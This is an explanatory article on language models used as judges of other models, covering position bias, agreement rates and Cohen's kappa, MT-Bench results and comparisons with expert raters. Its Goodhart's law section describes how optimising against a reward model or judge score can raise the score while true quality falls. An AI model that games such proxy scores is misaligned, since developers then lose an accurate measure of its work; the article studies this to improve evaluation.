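# Language models as judges of other models: their systematic biases and whether they can serve as a reference standard

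## How one language model grades another, and what a reference standard must do

A model judge is a large language model that grades the output of a language model, sometimes its own, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) traces the practice to an old difficulty in evaluation. Human judgment has long been the reference standard for the quality of a text, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its resemblance to a reference text, cost very little but work badly on questions with many good answers. A language model can apply written criteria to large numbers of open-ended answers. Developers now use its verdicts to compare models, to reward them during training and to filter synthetic training text for new ones.

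In many of these uses, nobody checks the verdicts against anything else. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it using rules of thumb, such as asking the same judge several times. People first used the judge as a proxy, a cheaper substitute for the measure they really wanted, but now use it as the standard for measuring other things.

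### From prompt to verdict

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, a question and one or more answers. It writes a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed form that a program can extract and count. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of model judges, published prompts of this sort. Its default prompt lists the qualities to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The paper also sets out three formats that are still in use.

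An invented example can illustrate all three. Two models are asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The right answer is 17:25. Model A replies only "17:25". Model B writes a friendly paragraph in which it adds the hours, then the minutes, gets the wrong answer, 17:15, and recommends reaching the platform early.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers together and picks the better one or declares a tie. If answer A has the right sum and answer B is wrong but looks more thorough, a judge that does the sum picks A, while one that skims may pick B. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins over many questions. Seeing both answers together helps the judge detect small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

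In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. It might give Model A a 7 for a correct but bare reply and, in a separate prompt, give Model B an 8. This takes little compute, because each new model needs only one pass through the questions. Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when someone replaces the judge. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that an answer with a 5 does not always beat an answer with a 4 when the same judge compares them directly. They add that a judge may prefer the first of three answers to the second, and the second to the third, without preferring the first to the third.

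Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary solution, to either kind of prompt. Given "17:25", the judge only has to compare each answer with it, and B's mistake is hard to miss. The judge's accuracy then depends on the quality of the reference. If someone had typed 17:15 by mistake, the same judge would probably mark A wrong. Many questions, such as how to word a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer to supply.

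The reference matters because the answers being graded can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a shopping problem whose total is $280, with two wrong answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 wrote out the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer right, even though it had solved the problem correctly on its own. Across ten mathematics questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve each problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as the reference, reduced them to 3. The judge wrote the reference itself, so the improvement came from solving the problem before it saw the other answers.

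Judges have improved a great deal on such material since 2023. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct labels. Without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label on 96% of items, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

In all three formats, the judge knows only what is in the prompt and what it learned in training. If it is grading an AI agent that edited files or changed a database, the agent's written account may look complete even when it doesn't match the actual files or data. A survey by You and colleagues covers a newer type of judge that runs code, opens files or looks up sources before it decides. On the benchmarks they compared, the gains from these checks were uneven.

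### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers and passes 65. Another 100 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, and so might a second run over the same answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the official vocabulary of measurement, uses the term "random error" for the part of an error that varies unpredictably between repetitions. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, so averaging over more repetitions reduces it. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent items, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 4.8 percentage points for 65 passes in 100 and about 0.5 points for 6,500 in 10,000.

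The JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. Grading more items makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this error.

A judge with a yes-or-no verdict can go wrong in two ways, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) keeps them apart. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its expected score from the judge is

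sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

That paper's illustrative judge wrongly fails 10% of correct answers and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. It gives 60% to a model that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. The mean judge error, meaning the judge's average score for a model minus that model's true average, is +10 points for the weak model and −6 for the strong one. The judge shrinks the real gap of 40 points to 24, but it still ranks the models correctly because its error rates are the same for both.

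A judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues gave judges the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model run with its reasoning switched off, scored 0.992 out of 1 for self-agreement. Yet the share of wins it gave to one position in the prompt was 19 percentage points away from the even split expected of an unbiased judge. This is position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears. Taking a vote over one judge's repeated verdicts removes random error but not bias. A panel of different judges does better only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between judges' errors separately from their accuracy.

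### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Most claims for a model judge rest on its agreement rate with people, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. In an invented example, a person and a judge each mark 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 84 + 4 = 88 answers, which is fewer than the 90 they would agree on if the judge passed every answer unread.

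Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. With an observed agreement of 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Kappa is zero for the judge that passes everything. If the person and the judge had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

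So kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the paper's validation sets are unbalanced by design, and on such sets kappa can fall sharply while raw agreement stays high. It is best to have both kappa and raw agreement. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, gives both for its GPT-5.5 judge, which matched the consensus of three human annotators on 90.8% of 997 cases, with a kappa of 0.857. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 36%, so chance can account for little of the match.

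Agreement and kappa must also be calculated on the same items. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human votes, Norman and colleagues report agreement of around 85% for the better judges but a kappa near 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but with three possible verdicts and chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figures leave out the items that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

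Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows which rater was right when the two differed, or which model, if any, their disagreements favoured. The 12 disputed answers in the table could split evenly between two competing models or all favour one, and both measures would be the same.

### Goodhart's law

The direction of a judge's errors matters most once somebody starts to optimise for its score. Goodhart's law is commonly put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the usual case in language models. Developers want helpful and accurate answers, which take people a long time to check, so they train a reward model to predict human preferences and optimise for its score. The simplest way is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which favours answers that the reward model overrates. Past some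 point, the score can keep rising while the quality falls. Developers can detect the fall only by checking the same answers with an evaluator they trust more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was able to plot the fall by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

How badly optimising a proxy goes wrong depends on how its errors are distributed. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score brings on average a fixed fraction of a point of true quality. That fraction is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, so optimising the proxy still improves quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines errors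 with thicker tails, where huge overestimates are rare but not negligible. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of true quality, the proxy score and true quality are negatively correlated among the top-scoring items, so optimising harder lowers quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a proxy can work well on typical outputs and fail only once strong optimisation reaches unusual ones, so mild optimisation may not reveal the problem.

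### Three conditions for a reference evaluator

Somebody therefore has to supply the more trusted verdict. The obvious candidate, when people are too slow, is a stronger language model. It would then be the reference evaluator, the one against whose verdicts another evaluator's errors are counted. To deserve that place it has to meet three conditions:

1. It is more accurate than the evaluator it checks on the items in dispute.
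2. Its errors do not favour the system being judged.
3. The size of its errors is knowable from something other than itself.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when it disagrees with another grader. Imagine that a cheap grader is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items and a strong judge on 92, and that they disagree on 10. The judge must then be right on 6 of those 10 and wrong on the other 4. On another 4 items, both give the same wrong answer. Even the judge's small advantage is established only for those 100 items. After optimisation, the answers that need checking are ones that training has selected for high scores from the cheap grader, and a judge with similar preferences may well score them highly too.

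A small judging error that favours one system can reverse the result of a comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The new version of a product gives good answers 65% of the time and the old version 63%, a real gain of 2 points. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points. If its sensitivity drops to 87% on the new version alone, the old version scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, a loss of a quarter of a point. A larger test set would only make people more confident in this false loss. A judge that slightly favours one style of answer can also show a gain where there is none.

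Measurement practice ordinarily requires an outside source of error estimates. JCGM's *5.1 measurement standard* defines a measurement standard as having a stated value and an associated uncertainty, and gives the example of a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. A model judge has no stated uncertainty. Its self-consistency cannot provide one, as the example of Qwen 3 8B shows, and neither can its stated confidence unless somebody has compared that confidence with results. The estimate has to come from trusted labels, which are verdicts from a source that a study treats as correct, such as an expert, a test suite or an answer key. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that both pairwise comparison and the grading of single answers need human-labelled data to estimate and correct the judge's error. It adds that comparing two models is more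 fragile than scoring one, because a correction that fits the first model may not fit the second. Schultzberg therefore calls for labelled samples from both versions of a product.

People are fallible too, and OpenAI concedes that even human preferences can fail to measure what its developers care about. Labels are trusted for a particular purpose, and experts' labels are sometimes wrong. But researchers can study those mistakes by consulting other experts or running experiments, without relying on the model judge.

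A judge can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record what people preferred, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. With an answer key, we can easily measure how often a judge is wrong on the train question. The letter of condolence has no answer key, so we have to measure the judge's error against the opinions of readers, who will not all agree, and their disagreement limits how reliable the measurement can be.

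## Agreement with human preferences in general conversation

When a question has no answer key, researchers usually test a judge by measuring how often its verdicts match people's. Zheng and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for evaluating judges. Its best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

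### The MT-Bench experiment

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and three much smaller ones, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B had not been trained as a chat assistant.

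The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues count as experts because they are more skilled than average crowd workers. Each rater compared pairs of anonymous answers on at least 20 questions, for $20 per 20 questions. The raters followed almost the same instructions as GPT-4, with a request to use the tie button sparingly, and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. Together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

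The agreement rate here is the probability that two randomly chosen raters, or a rater and the judge, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen comparison. These are the results for the first turn:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| A person and the majority of people | 90% | 81% |
| Two random guessers | 50% | 33% |

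The usually quoted figure of 85% agreement covers only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. The other 36% are likely to be harder, since they include every comparison in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Counting ties also removes GPT-4's small lead over people on the second turn, where people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66%.

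Leaving out ties can hide large differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures are 64%, 53% and 54%. Leaving out ties kept only about half of the sample for Claude and GPT-3.5, compared with 63% for GPT-4.

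A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other if it consistently picks the majority answer. Suppose that nine people in ten prefer answer A on every question. Two people chosen at random both pick A 81% of the time and both pick B 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 90% of the time. These figures are close to the 81% and 90% in the table. In this example, a judge that scores 85% beats the human agreement rate but still picks the minority answer on about 6% of the questions.

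In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues treat a person's agreement with the majority as the upper limit for GPT-4. GPT-4 is 5 points below that limit without ties and 15 points below with them. The limit is somewhat inflated because a person's own vote seems to count towards the majority, but it is a better standard than the agreement between two individuals.

The average also depends on which models are in the test. When Zheng and colleagues split the results by pair of models, leaving out ties, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. LLaMA-13B won only 2% of its coding comparisons and 15% of its writing comparisons, and answers that weak are easy to recognize as worse. A test split evenly between comparisons with 98% agreement and comparisons with 72% agreement would average 85%. For a developer comparing this month's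 model with last month's, agreement is probably near 70%.

### Raters who saw GPT-4's verdict

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues also showed the rater that verdict with its explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The rater could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Raters found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones.

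That is possible, since a rater who missed an arithmetic error would be right to change sides when someone pointed it out. But the experiment had no control group in which raters saw an equally fluent argument from another person, or one written for the worse answer, so we cannot tell how many of the 34% changed sides because GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 could also write a confident explanation for a wrong verdict, as it did with the $295 shopping bill.

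A later experiment suggests that people often move towards a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 crowd workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by a model. The researchers scored each model against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and false ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

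The two models often disagreed, with an F1 of only 0.62 between them, so it is unlikely that both would have gained so much if people had accepted only the correct suggestions. It is more likely that each group shifted its answers towards those of the model it saw. The effect on MT-Bench may have been weaker, because its raters had already voted, whereas these crowd workers saw the suggestions before deciding and were working on a deliberately ambiguous task.

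Another problem with asking people to review only their disagreements with a judge is that agreement is almost bound to rise. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, agreement between the judge and the majority of annotators rose from 0.79 to 0.97 after such a review. Nobody reviewed the cases where the annotators and the judge had made the same mistake. *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating the second figure as an independent measure of agreement, and the same caution applies to the 75% and the 34%.

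### Newer judges on the same questions

On MT-Bench, the best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people no more often than GPT-4 had in 2023. Norman and colleagues ran the judges, which came from nine providers, on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label between 79% and 85% of the time. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Norman and colleagues asked for one verdict on each pair instead of two and switched off or restricted the newer models' reasoning where they could.

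OpenAI's models have barely improved at matching human preferences on MT-Bench. Cohen's kappa was 0.451 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 0.457 for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, kappa roughly doubled between the same two models, from 0.31 to 0.61. The most likely explanation is that the models became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that MT-Bench scores barely reflect the improvement. When two raters agree only 81% of the time, a better judge has little room to raise its score.

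Across all 21 judges, kappa on MT-Bench ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which is between 34 and 41 points below the match rate. Chance is only part of this gap, because the match rate leaves out the ties and kappa appears to keep them. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If we consider only comparisons with a winner, two random guessers agree half the time, and a match rate of 85% gives

(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

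That is well above anything the judges scored. With ties counted, chance agreement is about one third, and the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 gives

(0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49,

which is about what the better judges scored in 2026.

The drop from 85% to 0.49 probably has two causes of similar size. Including ties lowers the agreement rate from 85% to about 66%, and correcting for chance lowers it further to 0.49. This is only an estimate, since the exact chance rate depends on how often each judge calls a tie. It fits the results on RewardBench, a third benchmark, where every pair has a winner and there are no ties to leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of the labels there, which should give a kappa of about 0.91. Norman and colleagues report 0.90, so chance explains nearly the whole gap between the agreement rate and kappa.

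Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight judges with one another and found that large differences in their use of ties changed both raw agreement and kappa. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they handled ties.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more. DeepSeek V3.2 was third on MT-Bench and thirteenth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

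Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges among the 21 differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, and with 2,391 comparisons the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.015. Testing all the judges on the same items makes the differences between them somewhat more precise, but a gap of one or two places still means very little. The larger moves are less likely to be noise. The same judges' kappas span a range more than four times as wide on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped the furthest, went from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.28.

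### Whether a judge can pass for a human rater

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model judge disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. The paper describes its method as a Turing test for judges: it puts a model in a group with three human annotators and checks whether the model's pattern of agreement distinguishes it from the humans.

The raters' task is narrower than judging conversation. They see a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and score the model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for accuracy. The 1,994 answers come from six question-answering datasets, including technical support questions and company documents. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored every answer.

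The first step is a correlation test, in which a model's scores must correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average of the three annotators' scores. Of the 54 models, 36 passed. Correlation alone is too lenient a test because it doesn't measure how harsh a judge is. If people score every answer either 0 or 1, a judge that matches their 0s but gives 0.5 in place of every 1 correlates perfectly with them, yet disagrees with them on every good answer.

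In the second step, Han and colleagues average the model's kappa with each annotator, subtract the average kappa between the annotators themselves, and divide by its standard deviation. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations between the model and a typical person. They call a model "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent, so 27 reached the top tier.

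The weakest part of the design is the human range. Three annotators make only three pairs, and a standard deviation based on three numbers is very uncertain. The human-like models have kappas between 0.753 and 0.806, so a fourth annotator with slightly different habits could change whether many of them count as human-like. Han and colleagues also give the human average as 0.801 when they compare the annotators only with each other, but recalculate it for each group that includes a model. As a result, one model with a kappa of 0.780 had a z-score of almost exactly zero.

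The ranking is also surprising given the results of Norman and colleagues. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from April 2024, has the highest z-score, but it came twentieth of 21 on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench. GPT-5-chat, a much newer model, missed the top tier. The reference answer probably explains much of this, since a judge given the right answer does not need to find it. Mixtral had also written some of the answers in the test. Its ability to pass for a human rater on this task did not carry over to those two benchmarks.

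Han and colleagues leave open how to interpret super-consistency. The four models might be filtering out individual mistakes or missing subtleties that divide careful readers. Neither explanation is needed, because a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other just by predicting the majority verdict, as in the example of nine people in ten, whether the majority is right or wrong.

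Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, using a modest set of labelled examples. Their test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees at least nearly as well as the all-human one. About 100 items are often enough, which addresses the problem of small samples. However, a model still passes by preserving whatever the raters have in common, including any errors they share.

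### When the raters may be wrong

When a judge and a person disagree, an agreement rate does not show which of them is wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) stress that both verdicts may be defensible. The three researchers and 13 models classified texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies with more reliable labels, the models and the researchers had trouble with the same texts. Models matched one researcher's label 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they didn't.

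Unclear instructions caused some of that trouble. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task and started again, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, and most of the recent models improved too. Sorting political texts differs from comparing chatbot answers, but an instruction to pick the better answer is much vaguer than a set of coding rules, so there is probably at least as much honest disagreement about conversation.

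A test of agreement counts all three cases as the judge's error. If one answer really is better in each of 100 comparisons, but the human labels are wrong on 15 of them, a perfect judge would agree with the labels 85% of the time, while a judge that reproduced every human mistake would agree 100% of the time. High agreement is good evidence that a judge can stand in for a typical rater, which may be enough for a developer who wants to know what users will like. But it can't show that the judge is right where the raters are wrong, as a reference for checking human labels would have to be.

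Even if we accept the raters' preferences as the standard, a judge's errors also make closely matched models harder to tell apart. Suppose that people prefer model A to model B in 52% of comparisons, and that a judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The judge will prefer A in 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 50.8% of comparisons. A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, so detecting it with the same confidence takes about six times as many comparisons.

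*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, then compared the resulting rankings with the one based on human votes. The median kappa was only 0.217. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges ordered 2 differently from the voters, two others 6, and the last 15. A majority vote of all five judges ordered 4 pairs differently, which was no better than the best single judges.

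For every judge, the number of misplaced pairs was within the range expected if its disagreements with voters were random. Noise alone could therefore have produced these rankings, although a test like this could easily miss slight favouritism. Two low-cost models, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, were among the judges closest to the voters and agreed with them more than the larger Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did. The cheaper models are therefore better predictors of Arena votes, but finding out whether they are also better judges of the answers would require checking the answers themselves.

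## Agreement with specialists, and errors found in the specialists' own labels

A visitor to Chatbot Arena might vote for a business plan that an experienced finance director would reject. For specialised work, researchers therefore compare model judges with specialists, and the results vary widely. In one study from 2026, a judge agreed with experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other. In two others, most off-the-shelf judges did little better than chance.

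*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on business problems that European executives face. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether language models and experienced researchers prefer the same AI safety research proposals. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used scientists' ratings of research ideas.

| Task | Experts | Judge | Judge and expert | Two experts |
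|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking six answers to a business problem | 47 | DeepSeek v4-Pro | τ = 0.47 | τ = 0.34 |
| Scoring the same answers on five qualities | 47 | DeepSeek v4-Pro | τ = 0.48 | τ = 0.35 |
| Marking the same answers against a checklist | 47 | DeepSeek v4-Pro | τ = 0.51 | τ = 0.43 |
| Choosing between two AI safety research proposals | 10 | Fable 5, the best of 19 models | 60% | 77% |
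| Choosing the research idea that a scientist rated higher | Thousands | A judge built on o4-mini | 41% to 55% | Below the 62% to 69% of specially trained models |

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings of the same items. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Six answers make 15 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 11 pairs and disagree on 4, τ is (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. This is the value for the judge and an expert. Two experts typically agreed on about 10 of the 15 pairs.

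### Answers to executives' problems

The 47 experts, who specialised in finance, marketing, business or product management, wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a company's situation in about 200 words and comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Six models answered the questions, with Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked highest and Mistral Large lowest.

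Two experts graded every answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and communication, and marked each checklist item as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Then they ranked the six answers by preference. Grading the answers to one question took about five hours.

Arnal and colleagues used DeepSeek v4-Pro as the judge on the same three tasks, because its maker had no model among those being judged. On all three, the judge's ranking agreed with an expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. It agreed even more closely with the two experts' average, with a τ of 0.54 or 0.55. Older automatic metrics did much worse. On 32 questions with expert-written reference answers, the τ with the experts' average scores was 0.29 for ROUGE and 0.21 for BLEU.

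The judge also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them. Averaged over the five qualities, the experts' scores were 4.14 for Fable 5 and 3.04 for Mistral Large, a gap of 1.1 points. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.8 points.

On the checklists, the judge scored every model lower than the experts did, by only 0.9 percentage points for Fable 5 but by 10.6 for Mistral Large. Fable 5's lead over the runner-up, GPT-5.5, was 3.5 points in the experts' scores and 9.9 in the judge's. If we take the experts as the standard, the judge's errors favoured the strongest model. A developer could rely on this judge to identify the best model, but not to measure how far ahead it is.

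Arnal and colleagues argue that the exaggerated scores produce the high correlations, and that it would be wrong to treat the judge as more representative than a single expert. Exaggeration alone can't be the cause, because τ depends only on order, and stretching the scores doesn't change their order. More likely, the judge ranked the models in much the same order from question to question, while each expert departed from that order more often. A judge that always gave the usual order would score well on agreement but miss every case in which a weaker model wrote the better answer.

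A model grader also helped to choose the questions. Writers had to keep revising a question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a Gemini Flash model graded an answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 as meeting no more than 60% of the checklist. This can make a question harder, but it can also produce a checklist that the grader applies too strictly.

The best evidence that the checklists were fair comes from 33 questions for which an expert wrote an ideal answer. Other experts, grading blind, found that these answers met 94.9% of the checklist items. However, the experts who wrote the answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for.

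### Choosing between research proposals

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 prompts. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored every proposal from 1 to 5. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

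Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Transcripts of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More often, the two disagreed about what to expect, such as whether a technique would generalise (23%), or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%).

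After the discussions, overall agreement between the two pairs fell slightly, from 53% to 49%. It rose only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, a figure based on 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident preferences and also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. After they limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 comparisons remained.

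Human accuracy on the 92 comparisons is an estimate. Each label came from one researcher, and Baig and colleagues checked it against scores from researchers in the other pair, often a different person for each proposal. These scores agreed with the label 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 comparisons where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Agreement was this high partly because the selection removed most of the comparisons on which the researchers disagreed.

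Fable 5 matched the label 60% of the time, and none of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance. Fable 5's score may be partly luck. With 92 comparisons, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 5 points, so we would expect the best of 19 independent guessers to score nearly 60%. Language models tend to give similar answers, so their expected best score would be somewhat lower. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which suggests some real ability.

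Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same prompt. It scored 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals for different prompts but 60% overall, so it must have got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt comparisons right. Guessing would have given about 9.

Baig and colleagues' explanation is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on this. The models' explanations suggest that the prompt drove 42% of their choices when both proposals had the same prompt, against 5% when the prompts differed. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-prompt comparisons rose by 17 points. At least part of the models' failure was therefore a consistent mistake about what to value.

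The way the proposals were filtered probably also made the test harder for models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many candidates, and graders built on the same model kept the ones they rated highest. Before the researchers read any proposals, this filtering had removed most of the weaknesses that such graders could detect, so the remaining proposals differed mainly in ways the graders had missed or misjudged. A model judge might do better on unfiltered proposals.

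A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Another comment suggested letting the models debate one another, as the researchers had. More effort on both sides could shrink or widen the gap between 60% and 77%.

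Scientists' preferences are regular enough that a model could predict them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* tests judges on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated for novelty, feasibility and probability. A judge built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, picked the higher-rated idea 43% of the time for novelty, 41% for feasibility and 55% for probability. The best publicly available reward model did so 49%, 53% and 55% of the time.

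The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' preferences. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. Each idea receives a score *s*, and the predicted probability that a scientist prefers idea A to idea B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. An extra term pushed the scores of two ideas further apart when the scientist had rated them further apart.

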